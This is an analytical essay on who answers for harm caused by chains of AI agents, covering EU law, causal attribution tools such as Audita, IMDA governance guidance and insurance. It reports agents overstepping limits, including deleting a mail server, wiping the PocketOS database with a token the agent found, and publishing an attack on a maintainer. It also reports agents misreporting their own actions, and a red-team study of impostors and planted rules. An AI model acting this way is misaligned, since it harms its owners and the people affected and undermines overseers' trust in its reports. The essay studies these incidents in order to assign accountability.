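The AI Act and the GDPR both give an affected person some right to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, rejected applicants may be entitled to clear and meaningful information about the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22*. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. These rights create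 a forum of the kind Bovens described.

The AI Act creates duties that regulators enforce, and people can complain to those regulators, but it contains no general right to damages. A victim who wants compensation needs a claim under another law. The GDPR allows claims for both financial and non-financial harm, although the Court of Justice has held that the claimant must show damage as well as a breach. An applicant might also sue under discrimination law. In some countries, a breach of the AI Act could support an ordinary negligence claim.

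In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, without creating strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a deployer had, for example, failed to monitor a system as instructed, and that this had probably influenced a harmful output, the court could have presumed the causal link between the failure and the output. The deployer could have tried to rebut that presumption. Victims as well as regulators could therefore have relied on a breach of Article 26.

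In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. The new Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help with proof, but the stationery firm can't use it. The firm is left with an ordinary negligence claim under national law, and the company and its suppliers hold most of the evidence in their records.

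## Tracing an outcome back through a chain of agents

When the purchasing company finds out that its agents have paid a fraudster, somebody has to work out how it happened. The fifth agent makes the payments, and its log may show only that it paid an approved invoice at 15:02. The mistake came earlier, when the second agent approved the supplier, and the vendor may hold the log of that step. EU law requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs, but a company could keep all its own logs and still be unable to explain a payment like this one.

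For each act, a useful record would establish:

- which agent acted;
- which person or company it acted for;
- what authority it had, and who passed that authority to it;
- what information it had at the time;
- whether anyone could have intervened.

The last item is easy to leave out because it concerns people who did nothing. Suppose six hours passed between the approval and the payment. If the manager received an alert in that time, she has to explain why she didn't act on it. If the company had arranged for nobody to be alerted, whoever made that arrangement has to explain it.

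### What a court would ask about the payment

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists six questions that the law must be able to answer about every act of an AI agent. The right-hand column applies them to the fraudulent payment.

| Subject | What a court would want to know |
|---|---|
| Legal person | Did the fifth agent act for the company or for the vendor? |
| Authority and delegation | Could whoever switched the agents on let them pay strangers, and could one agent pass that power to another? |
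| Capacity | Could the company legally make such a deal? (This is rarely in doubt for a company, but would matter if the user were a child.) |
| Rights and obligations | Did the order create a contract? |
| Enforceability | Can the company get its money back? |
| Liability | Who bears the loss, and how much of it? |

A good record can show whom the agent acted for and what authority it had. On other questions, it only supplies facts, and a court has to apply the law to them.

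Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can prove that an agent exists and that a system gave it access, but not that anybody validly granted it legal authority. If a junior employee had connected the agents to the bank account without permission, every login would still look correct.

Under the proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry links each agent to a legal person, and software checks each act against machine-readable legal terms before it goes ahead. Simulations to test AULA are still under way, and according to the proposal, harm would fall further as more participants registered. The purchasing company would gain little from a registry, since nobody doubts whose agents are involved. A registry would be more useful when agents from different organisations deal with each other. Some banks already block outside agents from customers'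 accounts, partly because they have no agreed way to verify an agent or establish what the customer authorised.

### Passing authority down the chain

Digital signatures can deal with part of this problem. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the purchasing workflow, signed delegation might work like this:

1. The company gives each agent an identifier and its own key, and records who is responsible for it.
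2. The head of purchasing signs a statement that the first agent may arrange purchases of office supplies, up to $5,000 an order, until the end of the year.
3. The first agent passes a job to the second with a narrower statement, perhaps for toner only, up to $400, today.
4. Each later agent adds its own signed link when it passes the job on.
5. Before any money moves, the payment system checks every signature and refuses the payment if any link grants more than the one above it.

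Without something like this, an agent has to take people's word for who they are. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose instructions stated who their owner was. The agents had no way to verify this, so an impostor could easily claim to be the owner.

But every signature on the fraudulent payment could be valid. If the second agent had authority to approve new suppliers and the amount was within the limit, the chain would prove that the company had permitted the payment. It would also identify who signed the original permission, and that person is a better one to question than the manager who clicked "approve".

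### Audita: from signed messages to a verdict

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines a record of this kind with a method for finding what caused a particular outcome. Du and Chen designed it for groups of robots and AI agents, but it would also suit an office. Each message between agents includes its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on, the change it is meant to cause, and a signature.

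At regular intervals, Audita computes a short digital fingerprint of all the messages so far in that period and links it to the previous one. The company, the vendor, an insurer and a regulator can each keep a copy. If anyone later alters a message, the fingerprints no longer match.

After something goes wrong, the analysis runs as follows:

1. Somebody defines the bad outcome, for example "money went to a supplier that does not exist".
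2. Audita follows the citations backwards to find every message that led there.
3. It discards commands that never took effect, such as an order that another agent cancelled.
4. It looks for the smallest set of messages that would have had to be different to avoid the outcome.
5. It reruns the process with those messages changed, and reports them as a cause only if the rerun confirms it.
6. It compares what each participant did with duties that somebody registered beforehand.

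Audita also treats omissions as possible causes. If the manager had a registered duty to check first payments to new suppliers, her failure to do so would be one.

Each cause gets a grade of

1 / (number of messages changed + number of other facts held fixed).

If withdrawing the second agent's approval would have been enough to stop the payment, that agent's grade is 1. If another agent had independently approved the supplier, stopping the payment would have required withdrawing both approvals, and each agent's grade would be 1/2. Unlike the shares in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, these grades don't have to add up to 1. The agent that approved the supplier and the agent that paid it could both have a grade of 1.

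The verdict separates causing harm from breaking a duty. The fifth agent may have caused the payment while doing what its rules required, in which case Audita reports it as involved but not culpable. Calling the second agent culpable only identifies a faulty part, and a person still has to answer for it. Du and Chen describe the verdict as an input to human and legal judgement.

### How well Audita did

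Du and Chen first tested Audita on groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen scored each method by the distance between the responsibility grades it reported and the correct ones, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
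| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors | 0.223 |
| Audita, knowing the right answer to each problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the right answer | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so any method that names only one agent would miss at least one responsible agent. Du and Chen derived the correct grades from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, which makes its low error less impressive, particularly to someone who rejects that theory.

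Du and Chen's tests on simulated industrial accidents are harder to dismiss. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never assigned blame, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. When they forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the forgeries shifted blame to an innocent participant in all 450 attempts, but the verdict from the signed record did not change. Deleting entries made the verdict less precise, but Audita flagged every deletion.

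In another 600 incidents, a malicious insider with a valid key made an innocent participant an actual cause of the harm. Audita correctly graded that participant's involvement at 1, but never found the participant culpable, and it identified the attacker.

The method has limits that matter to an ordinary company. It can't detect influence outside the recorded channel, so it missed some of the responsibility when Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere. Computation doubles with each additional candidate cause, so the method can handle only about eight in one second. All the evidence so far comes from simulations.

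The verdict also depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If the purchasing company never registers a duty to check new suppliers, nobody can breach it. An investigator should therefore ask who wrote the duties as well as who breached them.

### Running it again with one step changed

Reading a log can't replace the rerun. Suppose the log shows that the second agent read a flattering web page about the fraudulent supplier before approving the supplier. The page may have persuaded the agent, or the agent might have approved the supplier anyway. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript.

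To find out, an investigator restores the workflow to the moment before the approval, removes the page from the agent's input and lets the agent continue. She has to repeat this many times with and without the page, as in the simulations the UK taskforce suggests. If the agent approves the fraudster in 90 of 100 runs with the page and 88 of 100 without it, the page hardly mattered.

The restored copy also has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator could not have detected these differences by comparing the copies with one another. They arose because the saved state omitted the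 position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The differences might not have misled an investigator, since the final result was the same in all cases and no language model was involved.

The purchasing company has a further difficulty because its agents run on a model hosted by another firm. Audita's exact reruns need a fixed copy of the model and tightly controlled conditions, so the company can only get statistical evidence. It may not get even that if the provider has withdrawn the version it used.

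### How often software finds the mistake

Rerunning a workflow takes time, so many automated tools only read the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. For each run, experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, roughly the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

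Methods have since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) maps which steps used the output of which others, then traces how a suspicious step affected the rest. On the same collection, it found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%, which appears to be the best result so far. The step remains much harder to find than the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) found the agent in 74% of the 58 runs from a hand-built system but the step in only 33%.

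Some reported scores are far higher. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that located the exact step in 90.9% of failures from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. But the collection's makers created those failures by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). The same method found the step in only 27.1% of naturally occurring failures. Inserted errors may leave traces that natural ones don't, since the method still found 86.8% of them after Duan and colleagues masked the content words. On agent frameworks it had not trained on, the method did no better overall than always choosing the last step.

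Mistakes are also hard to locate in long runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested several methods on 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The paper's own method did best, but even its best result was within five steps of the mistake only 36.2% of the time.

| Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Best in 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 184 runs | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
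| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs with an inserted error | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| Natural failures, 218 runs | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| Long runs, 1,140 | Luo and colleagues | 23.6% |

Better models may help, although Luo and colleagues' method scored between 45% and 47% on Who&When with each of three models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. Audita loses its advantage on the Who&When logs because nobody can rerun them. A version that only read the logs identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly worse than asking a language model directly.

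At these rates, the tools can suggest where to look but can't justify blaming anyone. The top three suggestions from Duan and colleagues' tool included the marked step in 78% of one set of short natural failures, which would save an investigator a lot of reading. Even a tool with a perfect score would miss an agent that was supposed to supervise or check but stayed silent through the decisive error, because the experts' label does not name it. Du and Chen report such an agent in 58.7% of the Who&When runs.

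### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is also text generated by the model, and it may omit something that influenced the action or give a reason that made no difference. An investigator can test a stated reason in the same way as the web page, by removing it and running the agent again.

An agent may miss its own errors when asked to review its work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who gave models a wrong claim and varied only where it seemed to come from. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own thinking. An agent asked to explain a bad approval may therefore repeat its mistake with confidence.

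Agents also misreport what they have done. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent said it had deleted a secret, but the data was still recoverable. Another time it said it would reply "silently via email only" while posting in a public channel. Even Audita's citations are partly self-reports. An agent states which messages it acted on, and its signature proves only that it made the statement.

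### When everyone knows what happened

Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because somebody else had asked it to keep a secret, and the owner knew nothing about it.

The researchers published the chat logs, so the facts are fairly clear. They still ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent framework or the company that trained the model. They write that when agents set off each other's actions, responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and system designers. In one case, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a document of rules that the outsider could edit. The agent then shared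 the link with a second agent without being asked. An investigator who had only a log of the second agent's actions could not tell who was writing its rules.

The study was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are. Shapira and colleagues also go rather far in suggesting that, for some outcomes, no human can reasonably claim responsibility. Whoever gave an agent that much power without access controls looks a lot like Königs's careless engineer. We can't tell from the logs how to weigh that person's carelessness against everyone else's, since nobody had agreed beforehand who was supposed to prevent what.

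### An agent with no owner in sight

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) describes an agent that proposed a code change to matplotlib on 9 February 2026 and another to SymPy, a mathematics library, two days later. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the first under a rule against contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a post that accused him by name of insecurity and gatekeeping. The public evidence made clear which account had done this, but not who was running it.

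Manita and Amari compared six open-source organisations' policies on AI contributions. Only those of LLVM and matplotlib addressed autonomous agents. The other four (SymPy, OpenInfra, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation) made "the contributor" responsible but did not address cases with no human contributor. According to a message on SymPy's mailing list, in such a case "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment, which SymPy had not adopted by May.

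LLVM's policy comes closest to requiring an accountable party. Under it, the human contributor counts as the author of whatever the AI wrote and is expected to be able to answer reviewers' questions about it. This works because reviewers can refuse the code if nobody answers. Refusing code did not protect Shambaugh, though, since the agent needed nobody's permission to publish its post. An identifier linked to a registered owner would have helped him find the operator, but someone who wanted to stay anonymous could run an unregistered agent.

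### What the manager could say with a full record

If the purchasing company had signed every message and could rerun every step, the manager could explain that a fake web page had misled the second agent, that the agent usually rejected the fraudster when investigators removed the page, and that nobody had limited first payments. This would be a proper explanation that a court or an honest supplier could test.

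The same record would show how little time and information she had. It would be good evidence that she lacked the time and authority to prevent the payment, and a reason to look at whoever granted the agents' permissions.

Identifying a person does not guarantee that they will face consequences either. If matplotlib's maintainers had immediately learned who was running the agent, their policy would have let them ban that person and report the account to GitHub, which hosts their code. But the operator did not work for them and could have started another agent under a different name.

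## Designing a workflow so that its owner can answer for it

Neither the manager nor whoever gave the purchasing agents their permissions could have reviewed 2,000 orders a day. But people decided what the agents were for, which accounts they could use, how much they could spend, how the company would test them and what would make them stop. Those people had time to think about these decisions and can explain them afterwards. A workflow could therefore have an accountable owner even if nobody reviews its individual actions, as long as that owner really controls its design.

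IMDA takes broadly this position in version 1.5 of its framework for agentic AI, which it published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, "remain accountable for the agents' actions". Since nobody can watch everything the agents do, IMDA wants organisations to restrict them beforehand and focus human oversight where it matters most. The framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations are still legally accountable for their agents.

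### Who answers for which decision

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility inside an organisation among four groups. Senior leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security teams look for ways to attack them, and users follow the rules and report problems. Under this scheme, the purchasing company's leaders and product team are responsible for the missing limit on first payments. If the manager is only a user, she is responsible for little more than failing to report something odd.

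McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* divides accountability differently, into end-user accountability for deploying the agents, overseeing them and owning their output, and platform accountability for building, training and tuning them. McKinsey expects different people to hold the two when humans lead the work, but thinks the two are likely to be combined in "fully agentic" workflows.

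This view comes from McKinsey, which sells advice on organisation design and gives no evidence that combined owners are more accountable. Its example of a fully agentic workflow is a grocery retailer's system for recommending products, which can do much less damage than one that pays strangers. Combining the roles does have the advantage that the person who runs the agents can't blame someone else for how they were configured, but she has to be able to configure them herself. If the company simply added platform accountability to the purchasing manager's job description, she would have to answer for even more that she can't control.

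### Limits the agents can't ignore

An agent can break a rule in its prompt, such as "never pay a new supplier more than $500", unless the payment system refuses larger payments. IMDA prefers limits that the system enforces, especially for risky actions. It also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a manager who can approve payments of up to $5,000 could not let her agents spend $50,000.

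In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director signs a digital credential that sets out which employees' records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director doesn't approve individual salaries, but she can explain why that maximum was chosen.

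Limits can fail because they restrict the wrong quantity. A cap of $5,000 an order still allows an agent to spend $10 million a day by placing 2,000 orders. An agent can also get round the cap by splitting one large purchase into several small ones. The company also needs a daily limit on total spending, perhaps $250,000 if it normally spends $200,000, and a separate daily limit for new suppliers. If it usually makes 20 first payments to new suppliers a day and caps each at $500, a daily limit of $10,000 would rarely block normal payments. Even with these limits, the agents can waste any amount below them, and a cap on total payroll would not by itself reveal that the right sum had gone to the wrong people.

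The owner also has to test whether the limits work. IMDA recommends testing whole workflows repeatedly, attempting forbidden actions to see whether the system blocks them, and then introducing agents gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The purchasing company could have started with toner from suppliers it already knew.

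### Approval above a threshold

The company could require the manager's approval only for orders above a certain amount. She has time to check ten orders a day properly, so the threshold has to be high enough that only about ten a day exceed it. If the agents' volume doubles, about twenty will exceed it, and she will go back to approving orders without checking them properly unless she gets more time or the company raises the threshold.

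A fraudster can also charge slightly less than the threshold. IMDA suggests requiring approval for unusual actions too, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. For purchasing, a supplier's first invoice is probably a better trigger for approval than a large invoice from a supplier the company has used for years.

To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. A response time of 0.9 seconds would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. The rejection rate is harder to interpret, because if only one order in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1%. The company would learn more by inserting fake bad orders and counting how many the reviewer caught, much as the vendor in Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands.

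### Delay and reversal

The weekly review in IMDA's purchasing example depends on a contractual right to rescind. One reviewer could not properly check a whole week's orders, so the review would have to be selective too. The right to rescind works well against honest mistakes, since a reputable supplier will take back 400 boxes of toner if its contract requires it, but a fraudster will keep the money. IMDA's lawyers also point out that contracts tend to favour the party with more bargaining power, so a small buyer may not get such a right.

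Holding the money back is more useful against fraud. If the company delayed its first payment to each new supplier by 48 hours, somebody could check the supplier while the money was still in the account. The delay achieves nothing if nobody does the check, and it would annoy honest suppliers a little.

It is also easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers, according to another of IMDA's case studies. Agents handle the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. In the middle tier, an engineer must approve what the agents do, and agents don't handle the highest tier at all. Dayos regards everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, including requests for access to systems. But if an agent gives the wrong person access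 to confidential files, the company can withdraw the access two weeks later but can't undo the disclosure of anything that person has already read.

### What ten checks a day can find

Suppose the manager checks ten randomly chosen orders a day for 20 working days and finds nothing wrong with any of the 200. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents make no mistakes. If 1.5% of orders were bad, the chance of 200 clean checks in a row would be

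0.985^200 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, she can therefore rule out error rates above about 1.5%, but not lower ones. The agents placed 40,000 orders in that time, so as many as 600 of them could have been bad.

Her chance of finding at least one bad order in those 200 checks depends on how common they are:

| Bad orders | Number in 20 days | Chance that 200 checks find at least one |
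|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 400 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 18% |
| A single order | 1 | 0.5% |

If a faulty update made the agents get 5% of orders wrong, she would have about a 40% chance of noticing on the first day and a 92% chance within a week. Random checks are good at finding common errors like this, but to show with 95% confidence that no more than one order in 1,000 was bad, the rate assumed earlier, she would need about 3,000 checks with no errors, which would take 300 working days. If the vendor replaced the underlying model during that time, she would have to start again.

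Her checks are much less likely to catch a rare disaster. If one order among a day's 2,000 would ruin the company, her ten checks have a 0.5% chance of including it, and an audit after payment would be too late anyway. The company has to rely on hard limits for such cases.

She can improve her chances by checking some kinds of order more often than others. If the fraudulent order is among the day's 20 first payments and she uses all ten checks on those, her chance of catching it rises from 0.5% to 50%. But then she would learn nothing about the other 1,980 orders, so she needs some random checks as well. The agents must not choose which orders she checks, because they might leave out the ones she should see.

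### Independent checks and the power to stop

Software can check far more orders than she can. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, and one of its case studies describes agents that Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built to fill in security questionnaires. A language model judges whether each answer fits the evidence, a set of numerical scores tests it separately, and the system stops retrying if the answer hasn't passed both checks within three attempts.

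Such checks are less useful when the same things can fool both the checker and the agents it checks. If a checker caught 90% of the purchasing agents' two bad orders a day, one would get through about every five days. But if one of the two involved a fake web page that also fooled the checker, about 1.1 bad orders a day would get through, more than half of the total. A second model from another developer may help somewhat, but using different information would help more, for example by asking the bank whether the account belongs to the company named on the invoice.

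The owner also needs the power to stop the workflow without asking permission, since stopping 2,000 orders will upset many colleagues. But she will often be too slow. If the agents work around the clock and she takes an hour to answer an alert, they will place another 83 orders. IMDA therefore recommends that serious alerts halt the agents until a human has reviewed the situation, and that the system refuse an action by default if the person who should approve it is unreachable. The owner then answers for what triggers a halt and when to restart, which she has time to consider.

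### The nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 is a good test of this approach because both the company and its cloud provider, Railway, published their own accounts. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database in nine seconds. No supervisor could realistically have stopped it in that time, but people had made all the choices that allowed it.

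The access token the agent found is the clearest case. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token only to manage web domains and had no idea it could also delete stored data. Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens had blanket authority. In a blog post from Railway's side, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's process did not make it obvious which one to choose. By his description, the narrower tokens are restricted in which projects they can reach, but not in what they can do there. A token limited to the right project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's database.

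Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same storage volume as the data, so they seemed to be lost too. The most recent other backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

| Earlier choice | Who could answer for it | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the token in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | It did not know how powerful the token was |
| Making the most powerful token the easiest to create | Railway | Narrower tokens existed, but the choice was unclear |
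| Storing backups with the data | Railway, and PocketOS for relying on them | Railway's documentation mentioned it; Crane says the warning was "buried" |
| Letting programs delete data immediately, although its website allowed 48 hours to undo this | Railway | Automated scripts had long relied on immediate execution |
| Relying on written rules to restrain the agent | PocketOS and Cursor | Crane says he had set things up as the vendors advise |

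Those involved mostly blamed each other. Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token. Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, to which he replied, according to Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have made a statement.

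Crane's answer is weak, because the agent could find the token only where PocketOS had left it. His ignorance of the backups is a bit like John's ignorance of the treadmill after throwing away the booklet. But Railway had more power over most of these choices, and within days it extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. It also recovered the data from separate disaster backups, about 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane made contact. By then, rental firms that had made none of the choices in the table had spent a Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

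Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. The confession doesn't explain any of these choices. Crane draws a better lesson, that a system prompt can guide an agent's behavior but can't enforce any rules.

### Harm nobody foresaw

Accountability for design can become very general. If the agents cause harm in a way that nobody had imagined, holding the owner accountable for designing the workflow gives her nothing specific to explain and comes close to blaming her for using agents at all. IMDA's lawyers faced a similar problem because a developer's own decisions become more general as an agent gains autonomy, and they could not say how much detail the law should demand. In their story about Alice, whose assistant hacked a cloud provider to book a class, everyone could perhaps defend every choice they made.

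An owner can limit the damage without foreseeing how it will happen. A $10,000 daily cap on payments to new suppliers limits the loss whether the money goes to a fraudster, a company that an agent invented or somewhere nobody thought of. A forum can then ask the owner specific questions: how much the workflow could have lost in a day, who accepted that figure, and what a lower one would have cost. IMDA similarly expects organisations to decide whether the risk remaining after all their safeguards is tolerable. PocketOS did not need to predict that its agent would search for a token, because a backup stored with another company would have protected its data from the agent, a careless employee or a fire.

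Some harms also stop being surprising once they have been reported. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

I think this reply works for purchasing, where most losses are financial and the agents need only a few tools. It is less convincing for Alice's assistant. A payment cap doesn't prevent an agent from hacking a server or publishing an attack on somebody, and people buy general-purpose assistants because they can do almost anything on a computer. Their owners can't easily say what the worst outcome is, let alone limit it.

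### Designs that come from a vendor

The purchasing company also didn't design its agents. IMDA's discussion paper notes that a deployer's control depends on whether it uses a custom system or buys one off the shelf. The company may not be able to see why the second agent trusts a website, or to stop the vendor from changing the model.

IMDA's framework advises companies to ask vendors for information about what their agents can do, logs of the tools they use and access keys with narrow permissions. If the vendor refuses, the company should consider another product or giving the agents less to do. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own systems. Vendors will be less accommodating to a small firm, but it can set some limits without their help. Every morning, the purchasing company could transfer only that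 day's budget to the account the agents pay from. If the bank allowed no overdraft, the agents could not spend more than the balance, whatever the vendor had done to its software.

The company can't use having bought the design as an excuse, because it chose the product and connected it to its money. The manager has a better excuse, since she inherited the workflow from her employer as well as from the vendor. She could fairly answer for it if she could lower the caps, withdraw a permission and stop the agents on her own authority, and if she had time to check the payments. Checking ten at random and all 20 first payments would take an hour and a half a day, three times as long as she has now. If her employer refuses her the time or the authority, whoever made that decision should answer for the workflow instead.

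## Who bears the loss when no owner can pay or be found

The purchasing company has money, and the people its agents harm know whom to sue. Other victims may face an owner who can't pay or can't be found. Anyone with a computer and a model provider account can run agents, so a business can do a great deal of harm while owning almost nothing and employing nobody.

### €5 million of harm and €50,000 in the bank

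In another invented case, Marta sets up a limited company that runs a price-comparison website. The company has €50,000 and no staff, and agents do all the work. One night the agents break into the systems of 100 online shops to collect their prices, and damage the shops' order records. Each shop loses €50,000, for a total of €5 million.

Suppose the shops sue the company and win everything they ask for. The company pays out its €50,000 and closes. Although the court held it liable for the full loss, each shop gets only €500, or 1% of what it lost, and bears the other €49,500 itself unless it has insurance. Marta loses only what she put into the company, because the owners of a limited company don't normally have to pay its debts.

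Limited liability also affects what Marta does beforehand. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a night each year, and she could rule it out by spending €20,000 a year to confine the agents to approved websites. The expected harm is 2% of €5 million, or €100,000 a year, so the precaution is worth its cost. But her company can lose only the assets it has, so it has less incentive to pay for the precaution than it would if it had to cover the full harm.

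| What the company could lose | Expected loss per year | Is the €20,000 precaution cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €1,000 | No |
| €1 million | €20,000 | It costs the same |
| €5 million | €100,000 | Yes |

Strict liability would not help, because the company would still have only €50,000 to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the term "judgment-proof" for a party that has too little money to compensate its victims fully and therefore takes too little care. Large companies can be judgment-proof too if the harm is big enough. The paper examines whether the leading AI developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, roughly its estimate of the most insurers could feasibly cover.

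Marta could still be personally liable. In the United States she would probably use a limited liability company (LLC), which protects its owners from liability for the company's wrongs but not for their own, a limit that Bayern (2014) says people often misunderstand in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. If Marta carelessly gave the agents too much freedom, the shops could try to sue her personally, though this is worth doing only if she has money. The limit therefore matters more when the owner is rich. If the purchasing company moved its agents into a subsidiary with €50,000, victims could still argue that the parent's own staff had set up the workflow carelessly.

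### Contracts that pass the loss down, and owners nobody can find

Marta's company may have a claim against the vendor that sold it the agents, but vendors often exclude indirect losses and cap what they will pay. If the cap were a year's fees of €12,000, the shops would share €62,000, or €620 each. If the shops sued the vendor directly, the cap wouldn't bind them, because they never signed the contract, but they would have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care. The vendor would probably also argue that Marta's company misconfigured the agents or gave them too much access, a defence Rosanes describes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

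Sometimes no owner can be found in the first place. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. Agents from several companies work on it together, and three months later the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that authorised the connection.

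Bayern suggests that victims of ownerless software could sue its designer, if they can find him, or whoever keeps it running. A court might also seize the software's cryptographic keys and with them any digital currency it holds. That would work only if the software had money and the court could reach the computer it runs on.

### Five ways to find the money

If insurance were compulsory, Marta couldn't run agents without a policy, much as people in most countries can't legally drive without one. With €5 million of cover, the shops would recover all their money. An insurer that understood the risk would charge her at least €100,000 a year without the precaution and far less with it, so she would take the precaution. If she couldn't afford either option, her business had been profitable only because the shops were bearing its risk. But if the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless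 ones, it will charge them the same, and she will have little reason to be careful. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory cover for certain AI applications, along with strict liability for some kinds of harm.

A bond is money that Marta deposits with someone else before her agents may act. Even a bond smaller than the whole loss can change her behaviour. With a €1 million bond and the company's own €50,000 at stake, her expected loss would be €21,000 a year, slightly more than the precaution costs. But if the accident happened anyway, the shops would recover only 21% of their losses. Bonds are also expensive for small firms. Borrowing €1 million at 6% would cost Marta €60,000 a year, three times the price of the precaution.

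Compensation funds pay victims when nobody else can. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers, and motor insurers pay for it through a levy. If 10,000 companies that run agents shared the cost of one €5 million accident a year, each would pay €500. A fund can pay victims even when nobody knows who owned the agents. But a flat levy costs Marta €500 whether or not she is careful, and the shops would get their money without anyone explaining the loss to them.

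Under joint liability, if the vendor was also legally responsible for the harm, the shops could recover the full €5 million from it, and it could reclaim at most €50,000 from Marta's company. Vendors would therefore have reason to ask whether their customers have insurance, or to confine the agents themselves. They would also raise their prices, so careful customers would help pay for the harm careless ones cause. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't check whether its users are insured.

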